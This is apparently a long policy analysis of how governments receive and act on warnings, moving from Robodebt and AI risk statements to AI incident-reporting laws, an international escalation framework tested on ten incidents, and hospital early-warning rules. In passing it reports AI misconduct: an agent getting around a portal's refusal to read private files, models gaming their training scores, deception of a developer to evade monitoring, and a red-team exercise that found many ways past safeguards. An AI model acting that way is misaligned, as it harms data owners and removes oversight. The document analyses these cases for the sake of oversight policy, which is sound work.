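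The outside check then helped the departments defend the scheme. When the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it in 2017, Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice and later sent it with a false explanation. The department's head also signed a letter saying that the scheme was lawful, and the Ombudsman gave that letter substantial weight. Both departments cited the Ombudsman's report in their defence, and a new minister read it and felt reassured, although the reassurance had originally come from the departments under investigation.

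In March 2019 the Ombudsman cut a section on legality from a second report after the new head of Human Services wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain". The government's solicitors cast doubt on that position 19 days later. The Ombudsman had not yet published the report, but she did not correct what she had told him.

The longer officials stayed silent, the more awkward it also became to give a warning. The commission concluded that the department's chief lawyer overstated the case for averaging in 2018 partly because honest advice would have led people to ask why she had not given it in 2017. In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, Mulgan (2024) puts much of the responsibility on heads of legal divisions who did not pass on their staff's doubts.

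The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) judges several people less harshly. Of the six people referred by the royal commission, it finds that two engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading Social Services in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It clears the other four, including the chief lawyer and Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission that year, and ministers worked mainly from summaries. The report also accepts that some officials honestly believed averaging was lawful as a last resort, since the department had long used it in a limited way. They may have seen the 2014 advice as an overcautious reading of the law.

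Both inquiries point to legal advice as the remedy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said that competent independent legal advice before the Cabinet meeting would very likely have stopped the scheme in that form. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended attaching legal advice to budget proposals and requiring departments to finalise any draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. Under that rule, by mid-November 2018, a year before the averaging stopped, someone would have had to either finalise the Clayton Utz draft or sign a reason, however poor, for not doing so.

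Lawsuits ended the scheme. A tribunal ruling cancelled only one person's debt, so the department could lose a case and keep pursuing everyone else's debts. In 2019, two women sued in the Federal Court and challenged the legality of averaging itself. The department recalculated the first woman's debt and tried to avoid a ruling. But it needed legal advice to defend the case, and that advice led to the Solicitor-General's opinion. The people who had given earlier warnings could not make anyone reply by a set date.

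Robodebt is still only one case, and inquiries examined it because it went so wrong.

### A memo at the Dutch tax authority

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had wrongly cut off parents' childcare benefits during a fraud investigation and should compensate them. Managers set the memo aside. It became public in 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021 over the scandal, which had by then grown to tens of thousands of families. Palmen later became the junior minister in charge of compensating the families.

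Her memo concerned a few hundred parents and included a remedy, so it was unusually easy to act on. But paying those parents would have meant admitting that the authority had treated them unlawfully, and other families could then have asked to be paid too.

### General warnings about advanced AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that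 training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring.

An official who received the Clayton Utz advice could check it against a statute, and the remedy was to stop averaging. The 2023 statement contains no claim that an official could check in this way, and it calls for priority without naming a measure to take.

There is also no accepted way to quantify the risk. For nuclear reactors, engineers can list the ways a component may fail and combine the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) explains that this method is hard to apply to general-purpose AI, because nobody can list its failures in advance. Most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is therefore qualitative, which makes it hard to use for comparing policies.

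Some measures may be worthwhile even when officials disagree about the risk. For example, one official might put the probability of an AI takeover at 20% and another at 0.1%, while both value the loss at $1,000 trillion, about nine years of world output. An inspectorate that costs $1 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk is worth $2 trillion to the first official and $10 billion to the second, so both should support it. A halt to AI development that costs $5 trillion and removes half the risk is worth $100 trillion to the first but only $0.5 trillion to the second, who should oppose it. The inputs are guesses, and a sceptic can fairly object that anyone could justify almost any precaution by naming a large enough disaster.

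Some general warnings include a specific request. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal capacity to monitor and stop dangerous AI development. They favour using it for a worldwide halt, but argue that even people who doubt the need for a halt should want governments to be able to order one. This request is much more specific than a call to prioritise AI risk, but it requires rival governments to cooperate, and no single ministry could carry it out.

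### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point to alarms and forecasts that proved wrong. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

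Governments also suspect the warners' motives. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and strict rules may burden a company's smaller competitors more. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several signatories sell AI or security services.

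The companies' motives are a weaker reason to dismiss their warnings than they seem. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies preparing to sell shares to the public while trying to convince governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks. Talk of extinction could frighten investors as easily as attract them. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and many academics who signed the statement had no AI company to promote. A self-interested warning can also be correct, and hospitals would benefit from stronger defences even if the companies' timeline of months was wrong.

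The record of failed forecasts is a better reason for doubt, though it counts more against confident timelines than against the danger itself. GPT-2 was far less capable than the systems of 2026, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about them. Christiano's three-year limit makes his warning easier to test than most, but if by "high" he meant, for example, 30%, the most likely outcome would still be no takeover.

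### Replies in autumn 2026

President Trump's position on AI shifted considerably that autumn. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In October he set up a task force under the director of national intelligence, and in early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as the United States did not fall far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

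Trump and President Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

On 30 November, Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. It also said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. According to Business Quarter, he wanted international principles before a dedicated British law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September.

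These governments had clearly heard the warnings. Trump cited the race with China as his reason for rejecting strict rules, so he did not simply ignore the issue. But nobody has published a reply that would count as a considered decision, such as one with an estimate of the risk, a list of the options and a description of the evidence that would change the government's mind. Burnham's plan comes closest to a commitment because it has a date and a forum, though it depends on other countries agreeing.

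Specific findings about AI can stall too. In October 2024, about 40 researchers at an exercise run with the US standards agency found 139 new ways to get past the safeguards of AI systems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the agency never published its report on the exercise, reportedly to avoid conflict with the incoming administration. That administration's AI plan later called for the same kind of testing.

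### Weak encryption and the NSA

A warning about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, got a much firmer response. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. They promptly alerted the US government and worked with officials on what to disclose and when, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, urged a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are designed to resist quantum computers, and they use different mathematics, which the weaknesses do not affect. Both companies now plan to switch their systems by mid-2027, years earlier than they had previously planned.

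Almost none of the obstacles that held up the Robodebt warnings applied in this case. One agency was responsible for judging the claim and had the mathematicians to do it. The remedy already existed and the government favoured it, so nobody had to admit a mistake to act sooner.

Experts can also check some cryptographic claims quickly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and a smaller advance against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. As *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, anyone can run the attack code on a weakened version of HAWK for a few hours and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check, because even a computer-verified proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

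It is unclear how fast the system worked because the companies have not said when they made the later discoveries. The NSA's response has also gone well beyond fixing the weaknesses. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026), citing a Reuters report of 6 December, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused this research at the agency's request. The NSA is also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important code-breaking results first. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that such restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

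Seeing a weakness first would help the NSA warn others, but it would also let the agency exploit the weakness before anyone fixed it. People outside the arrangement have little information. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained of having to base security decisions on "whisper networks". The restrictions could also discourage future reports, because a company that expects to lose a line of research may take longer to tell the government about its findings.

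## What reporting laws cover, and how a proposed framework did on ten incidents

The officials who warned about Robodebt could not make anyone answer them by a deadline. California, New York and the European Union now set deadlines in their rules on AI incidents, but these bind the companies that must report, not the governments that receive the reports.

### The rules in December 2026

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the Californian and European rules with those of older industries. The table adds New York's law.

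| Rule | What a developer must report | To whom | Reporting deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, and a police or safety agency if people are in imminent danger | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
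| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | The regulator in the country where the incident happened | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | Start date of August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | As in Article 73, but 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |

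California's four kinds of critical safety incident are:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds as in the law's whistleblower rules (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage)
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

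Only the deception category applies before anyone has come to harm.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, covering death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. But the reporting duty in Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. It has almost nothing to apply to until the rules that define these systems take effect, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, to as late as December 2027 for most of the systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code sets deadlines in days for these reports.

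Recipients mostly decide what to do with the reports they receive. According to the text of SB 53 on CounselStack, California may, but doesn't have to, pass reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual report containing only anonymised, combined information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

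### The Medicare breach under these rules

Neither American law would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. New York's was not yet in force, and the breach fell outside SB 53's reporting categories. The agent stole no weights and injured nobody, and reading files on a statistics portal falls far short of a catastrophic risk. The deception category is the closest fit because the agent got around a refusal, but it covers only a model that deceives its own developer, and this refusal came from the Australian portal.

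If the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had until 27 August to report it, 15 days after its security team recorded the incident. A California Legislature analysis of the bill starts the 15 days from the incident itself, which would have made the deadline 4 July, more than five weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach. The final law starts them from discovery, which is fairer to the company but sets no limit on how long discovery can take.

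The European code fits the case better. Its signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days if they find, or think it reasonably likely, that their model was involved. Counting from 12 August, the report would have been due on 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. OpenAI has signed the code, but it could argue that an experimental model for internal use falls outside it, or that a breach with so little damage was not serious.

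Even a report filed on time would have gone to authorities in California or the EU, not to Services Australia, which needed the information. None of these rules requires a developer to notify the owner of a system its model has broken into. California's list of recipients does not include foreign governments either, so the US federal government would have had to pass the information on.

### The Tumbler Ridge flag under these rules

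None of the four rules would have required OpenAI to call the Canadian police in June 2025. SB 53 took effect six months later, and its 24-hour duty to tell the police applies only when a critical safety incident has put people in imminent danger. A user's account of gun violence is not a critical safety incident, even if the attack is imminent.

SB 53 was in force by the time of the shooting in February 2026, but there were too few casualties to meet its catastrophic-risk threshold, and its definition doesn't cover an ordinary shooting. Under the European code, a company should report a death if it even suspects that its model contributed, but this duty starts after the death. A European regulator would have learned about the Canadian shooting within ten days, after the local police already knew.

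### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez and colleagues wrote their framework for a different purpose, to decide whether an AI incident in one country needs a response from several. They work with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme, and The Future Society, a non-profit. They collected 27 candidate criteria from AI law, incident databases and other industries, and kept those that were relevant, had a precedent and seemed usable with the information available at the time. For example, they dropped the attacker's intent because assessors seldom know it at the start, and because health officials must report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

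An assessor applies the criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" calls for international action, "alert" means sending other countries a warning or an offer of help, and "discard" means no international response.

1. Was AI a causal factor? If not, discard. If the answer is unclear, keep the case while somebody investigates.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws leave out military uses, but this framework proposes no exclusions.
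3. Has an immediate trigger occurred? There are three: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer that cannot confirm it is able to correct or shut down its system. Any one of them means escalate.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If it shares a root cause with another recent incident, assess their harm together.
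5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, such as physical injury, financial loss or privacy (5a), and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale (5b)? If both, escalate.
6. Does the incident's spread need international coordination? Confirmed harm in two or more countries means escalate. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if stopping it requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible. Other harm that is spreading across borders leads to an alert.
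7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. Was there a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? If so, alert. Otherwise, discard.

The order is sensible. The immediate triggers come before any question about harm, so a theft of model weights can qualify before anyone is harmed. A case that fails the severity test can still qualify in three other ways.

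For Criterion 7, an assessor estimates *D*, the share of the change that nobody can undo, on a scale from 0 to 1. The assessor makes a separate estimate for each of four steps in recovery: stopping the process, regaining control, restoring the technology and restoring society. Since *D* is rarely known at first, the assessor uses the worst value consistent with the first reports.

This rule draws on an argument by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) that keeping options open has a value of its own when harm may be permanent and better information is expected. But early reports of a serious incident rarely rule out permanent damage. If *D* starts near 1 for most cases, it cannot help an assessor decide which to deal with first.

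### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten real incidents, and varied the facts of each to see when the outcome changed.

| Incident | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked spying with Anthropic's coding tool | Escalate | Severity (5b) |
| Sexualised images of real people made with Grok | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions (6) |
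| Exposed database at Moltbook | Alert | Near miss (8) |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Cross-border spread (6) |
| Coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert | Hazard (8) |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI role (1) |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use (2) |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Discard | AI not a cause (1) |
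| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Combined severity (4 and 5b) |
| Disinformation planted in AI training data | Escalate | Combined severity (4 and 5b) |

Of the ten incidents, five were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI role, such as the spying campaign. The near-miss criterion, criterion 8, also did well on the Moltbook security hole. Security researchers reported the hole before anyone was known to have exploited it, so the actual harm was small, but criterion 8 still applied because other platforms for AI agents might have the same weakness.

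This is weak evidence that the framework works. The researchers chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the results without independent raters. They acknowledge that ten incidents cannot cover every type of risk and that other assessors might have judged differently. Two of the incidents also overlap, since the planted disinformation was part of the Russian campaign.

The scoring is also inconsistent. The military case was discarded as out of scope, though criterion 2 excludes no domain. It would otherwise have been escalated, with an estimated severity of 5. The ricin plot was discarded before anyone had established whether AI was involved, though criterion 1 keeps cases in which AI's role is unclear. In the Grok case, the combined severity is 3 in the results table and 4 to 5 in the discussion. Some of these may be drafting errors, but if the people who wrote the criteria apply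 them unevenly, an official under time pressure probably will too.

The larger gap is that the test looked for missed incidents but hardly checked for false alarms. All ten incidents were serious enough to attract attention. Criterion 6 sets no minimum severity, so under a literal reading, a chatbot that gave wrong advice about baggage fees to one traveller in France and another in Spain would warrant an international response. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). If several people independently applied the criteria to a random hundred of these, the results would show how often they agree and how many trivial cases they escalate.

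### Why the framework discards Tumbler Ridge

Gomez and colleagues list the Tumbler Ridge case as "Failed escalation of credible risk signal" and discard it at the first criterion because, on the facts they used, AI was not a cause of the danger. OpenAI's systems had helped detect it by flagging the violent conversations.

This is reasonable for a framework about international response. In June 2025 the case needed one call from a company in San Francisco to the Canadian police. Other governments had nothing to contain and didn't need a warning about this user. If the framework accepted every crime that somebody had discussed with a chatbot, it would take in many cases that police already handle, just as they handle murders planned by phone.

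The case was discarded based on a fact that has become less certain since Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on avoiding detection. In one of the study's variations, the chatbot encourages the attacker, and the case passes criterion 1. Eight deaths could then easily reach level 4 or 5, so whether the same shooting is discarded or escalated could depend on one disputed fact.

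But even an escalation would be about the shooting. Neither the framework nor any of the four sets of reporting rules would cover the earlier decision not to call the police, because they all apply to harm that an AI system has caused or may cause. A developer's decision to keep a danger to itself does not count as such harm, so the developer does not have to record, count or explain it.

The American duty to report child sexual abuse material works differently. An online service breaches it by failing to report what it knows, regardless of what part its own product played. No comparable duty exists for planned violence, and Canada's Bill C-34 would not clearly create one. A good argument against such a duty is that companies facing penalties for failing to report would probably report far too many people.

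Gomez and colleagues mention a milder option, which is to treat a developer's faulty threshold as a hazard under criterion 8. The outcome would be an alert if other developers' thresholds could fail in the same way. That seems quite likely, since several of these companies face the same problem and none of the six that Cheon and colleagues studied disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral. The alert also wouldn't have to name a user. However, somebody would have to notice that the threshold was faulty, and the public heard of the disagreement at OpenAI only after a massacre.

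Gomez and colleagues also use Tumbler Ridge to illustrate what goes wrong when developers must wait for confirmed harm, so their framework discards one of the cases they use to justify it.

### Data, definitions and triggers

The study concludes more broadly that a trigger depends on two other layers, definitions and data. A rule such as "report any sharp rise in psychological harm from chatbots" is useless until somebody has defined psychological harm and decided what counts as a sharp rise. Someone also has to measure the harm, and the person applying the rule needs access to the measurements.

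Definitions are weakest for manipulation and psychological harm. The severity scale is built around tangible outcomes such as deaths and financial losses. Neither the Grok case nor the chatbot case clearly reached level 4 in any single category, and both escalated only because they crossed borders. The scale also doesn't account for who is hurt, so harm to children gets the same score as harm to adults. Nearly a tenth of the Grok images one investigation recovered were sexual depictions of minors.

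The data layer has two gaps. The first is in spotting faults that several companies' models share, which requires information from all of those companies. They could supply it by agreeing on common categories and pooling their figures. The second is in detecting campaigns like the Russian one, most of whose parts left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. Pooling would not have revealed that campaign; intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors connected its parts. Finding the next one would require a standing link between AI regulators and intelligence services, which is much harder to arrange than pooling data.

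Public databases cannot fill these gaps yet. They depend largely on news coverage, and most entries in the AI Incident Database appear weeks or months after the event. More than a third of recent incidents cannot be traced to a known developer. Abraham and colleagues point out that the number of recorded incidents may rise because a system has become more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because journalists have become more interested.

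It is debatable how much of this has to come before any trigger can work. Gomez and colleagues describe definitions and data as preconditions, and warn that a framework built in the reverse order may be complete on paper but impossible to run. But a government that waits for agreed definitions of psychological harm could wait many years. Their shorter summary, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado, 2026), suggests using working definitions now, even imperfect ones, and improving them later. That is probably the better course, because applying a rough definition to real cases is one of the few ways to find out what is wrong with it.

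### Waiting for confirmed harm

SB 53 requires a developer to report stolen model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. Suppose someone steals the weights of a model that could help design a biological weapon. The developer may discover the theft within days, but any attack might come a year later in another country, where investigators would have no obvious way to tell which model the attackers had used. The developer wouldn't know that the theft had led to injuries, so its legal duty to report may never take effect.

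Detection asymmetry is most dangerous in cases like this, where the developer who sees the hazard has little incentive to report it. Gomez and colleagues conclude that reporting should be mandatory and that the duty should depend on things a developer can observe, such as a theft or a model's behaviour. Their argument is strong for stolen weights but weaker for the Medicare breach, which went unnoticed for 54 days. A duty to report would not have helped during that time without a duty to look for breaches.

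Other industries don't wait for victims:

| Regime | What forces a report | Does harm have to come first? |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization's health regulations | Any case of four named diseases, or two "yes" answers to four questions about an outbreak | No, beyond the first case |
| Nuclear accident convention of 1986 | An accident whose radiation could cross a border | No |
| EU cybersecurity directive for essential services (NIS2) | An incident that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or loss | No |

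The health regulations are the model for criterion 3. Countries must always report smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and new types of human influenza. For other outbreaks, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the organisation within 24 hours, even if the cause is still unknown.

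Copying the list for AI is hard because some triggers would require judgement. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but deciding whether a chatbot gave "expert-level assistance" with a weapon is a matter of degree, which makes that trigger closer to a threshold. Chemistry students, novelists and safety testers all ask chatbots about dangerous substances, and an anxious company might report many of them. Theft of model weights is a much clearer trigger, because whether it happened is a question of fact, and it should be rare.

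Requiring confirmed harm before a report amounts to setting the threshold for reporting at close to 100% certainty, which makes sense only if a false alarm does far more damage than a justified one would prevent. If a stolen model could help someone build a weapon, a false alarm would do far less damage than a justified one would prevent. Waiting for confirmation also makes a report less useful, because some of the harm has already happened by then.

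The European code already does better than SB 53 here, because its five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches covers theft of model weights and doesn't depend on an injury. But the code is voluntary and has no separate channel for near misses. A developer may mention a near miss in the follow-up to a serious incident, and the final report can come as late as 60 days after the incident is resolved.

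### Judging incidents one at a time

Grok's users were not acting together, and a single image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity. A reviewer who assessed images one at a time would never escalate, even though thousands appeared every hour. SB 53's catastrophic-risk test refers to a "single incident", and the EU AI Act also has no rule for adding small incidents together.

The EU's financial rules require firms to count related technology failures together. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks and insurers must report major technology failures, and a cost of more than €100,000 is one of the criteria for deciding whether a failure is major. Every month, firms must check for failures from the previous six months that appear to share a root cause, and add them up. Four such outages that cost €30,000 each would count as €120,000, which is over the limit.

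Gomez and colleagues adapt this idea in criterion 4, which counts incidents together if they share one of three kinds of cause and occur close enough in time. The window is about 30 days if the incidents share technology, such as the same model; 60 days if the systems are used in similar ways or by similar people; and 90 days if different models behave in the same harmful way, for instance by flattering users.

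These windows seem too short. Investigators linked the parts of the Russian campaign months or years later, and the framework cannot reopen a closed window. The researchers could group those incidents in their test because they already knew the incidents were connected. They concede that the criterion also needs a category for incidents by the same attacker.

The Medicare breach, which came two months after the study, shows how grouping incidents can affect whether they are escalated. On its own, the breach would probably have led to an alert or a discard, because the agent read files in one country and little harm followed. But OpenAI's review found many incidents, including this one, affecting more than 100 organisations. If an assessor treated them as one cluster, harm in two countries would be enough to escalate it. However, a 30-day window starting on 19 June would have closed on 19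 July, more than three weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach. Starting the window when someone discovers an incident would fix this problem.

Grouping incidents would also make many minor faults look like one emergency if "root cause" were defined loosely. Large AI products share so many components that an assessor could connect almost any two incidents. Grouping is easier under DORA, because each firm groups its own failures and usually knows what caused them.

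### Thresholds that nobody can test

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident includes an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer who finds a strange log entry cannot apply that test without a list of the relevant obligations, an interpretation of each and some idea of how a violation would look in her data. Gomez and colleagues expect developers either to invent their own thresholds, which will differ, or to wait until the harm is undeniable.

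They propose agreeing on measurable stand-ins before an incident happens, and testing them by walking staff through realistic cases. For privacy, a stand-in might be a model opening any file that a website's owner had not made public. The Medicare agent would have met that condition on the first morning, and software could have checked for it.

SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage are fairly easy to test, but they exclude almost every incident so far. A company can also learn to stay just below a published threshold. The safest rule is probably to require a report whenever a threshold is crossed, and also whenever a developer knows of serious harm, even if no threshold has been crossed.

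### Standing conditions

OpenAI's figure, that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, measures an ongoing condition. Anthropic has published the same kind of figure for 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had a severe potential for what it calls disempowerment, such as a distorted view of reality, and between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 had a mild potential.

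Rules built for single events handle such figures badly. ChatGPT has users in many countries, so criterion 6 is met from the first day onward. A permanent escalation would soon become meaningless, but without one, officials may not notice when the problem gets worse.

Gomez and colleagues propose the method that banks use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every day, measures the normal level, and escalates when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI counts users per week and Anthropic counts conversations, so nobody can tell from these figures whose product is doing more harm. The companies would then need to measure continuously, instead of publishing occasional studies as they do now, before anyone could set a sensible tolerance.

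The measurement looks feasible with a large enough sample. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the 0.07% has risen by a fifth, to 0.084%, which would be about 100,000 more people a week. In a random sample of 10,000 users, the expected number of cases would rise from 7 to 8.4, too small a change to distinguish from chance. In a sample of a million, it would rise from 700 to 840. Chance typically moves a count that size by about 26, so the rise would be obvious.

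Choosing the tolerance is harder. A rule triggered only by a jump of 10% in a month would miss a steady rise of 2% a month, which adds up to 27% in a year. A rule based on the rate would also miss growth in the number of people affected, which would double if ChatGPT's audience doubled and the rate stayed at 0.07%. A sound rule would need limits on sudden jumps, slow rises and total numbers, and each extra limit would produce some false alarms.

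A stable rate of incidents can still be unacceptably high. Abraham and colleagues, borrowing from public health, describe six phases for a type of incident, from no known cases to rare and under control. In the phase they call "endemic and unmitigated", the rate has stopped rising but stays high because nothing has reduced it. Setting the tolerated rate at today's level would treat such a harm as normal. Developers now in effect choose the tolerated rate themselves, because no regulator has set one.

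Abraham and colleagues tried to identify the phases by statistics alone, but this didn't work, so they recommend panels of experts who use the statistics as an aid. They had unusually good data for self-driving cars because California makes companies report both collisions and miles driven. They found only 75 incidents in more than ten years of news coverage, reported 170 days late on average. Chatbot developers have no comparable duty to publish how many people use their products and how many are harmed, so a panel judging psychological harm today would have to rely on figures the companies chose to release.

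## What hospitals and aviation show about escalation rules

Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten past incidents they had picked themselves. Hospitals offer a harder test, because researchers have randomly assigned written escalation rules to some hospitals and compared those hospitals with the rest. Ward patients often show signs of trouble for hours before a cardiac arrest, so staff usually have a signal and enough time to act on it.

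### Early-warning scores

Many hospitals use an early-warning score, which gives points for each abnormal vital sign and adds them up. British hospitals mostly use NEWS2, which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. An invented patient might score as follows:

| Measurement | Reading | Range that scores 0 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 12–20 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation of the blood | 95% | 96% or more | 1 |
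| Extra oxygen | No | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 111–219 | 1 |
| Pulse | 104 | 51–90 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 36.1–38.0°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** |

A total of 5 or more requires an urgent review by a clinician trained to treat acutely ill patients. A total of 7 or more requires an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills, and this patient would reach 7 if her pulse rose to 111. None of her readings is alarming by itself, and a busy nurse looking at them one at a time might well move on to the next patient.

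The threshold produces both missed cases and false alarms. According to *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, a threshold of 5 misses about 15% of the episodes it should catch, and the score can generate over 35 alerts per 100 patient-days. That would be about 175 alerts a day in a full 500-bed hospital. The rule is also less automatic than it looks. Some patients with long-term illnesses always score high, so under national guidance, nurses should use their judgement about whom to see first.

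### The MERIT trial

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports a trial that randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to set up medical emergency teams and 11 to carry on as before. Each team includes at least a doctor and a nurse from the emergency department or intensive care, and comes to the ward when staff call.

The trial used a list of triggers instead of a total score. Staff had to call the team for a breathing rate below 5 or above 36, a pulse below 40 or above 140, a systolic blood pressure below 90, a sudden drop in consciousness, or repeated or prolonged seizures. They could also call if they were seriously worried about a patient. The patient in the table meets none of the numerical criteria, so only a worried nurse would have called the team for her.

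Staff in the 12 hospitals had four months of lectures, videos and reminders, and carried the criteria on their ID badges. The investigators then counted events for six months.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without teams | Hospitals with teams |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |
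| Any of these three events (main outcome) | 5.86 | 5.31 |

Calls nearly tripled, but the main outcome hardly differed. If the teams had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

Even with training and badges, staff also often failed to call the team when the rule required it. They had called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care. The rate for all patients who met the criteria was probably higher, because this figure leaves out those who got a call and recovered on the ward, but staff still missed a great many required calls.

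The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from the teams. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams*, explain that the investigators had expected 18 hospitals to give them a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in the main outcome. But events were rarer and the hospitals more varied than expected, so the investigators later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals. After adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from 2.4 fewer events per 1,000 admissions to 1.9 more.

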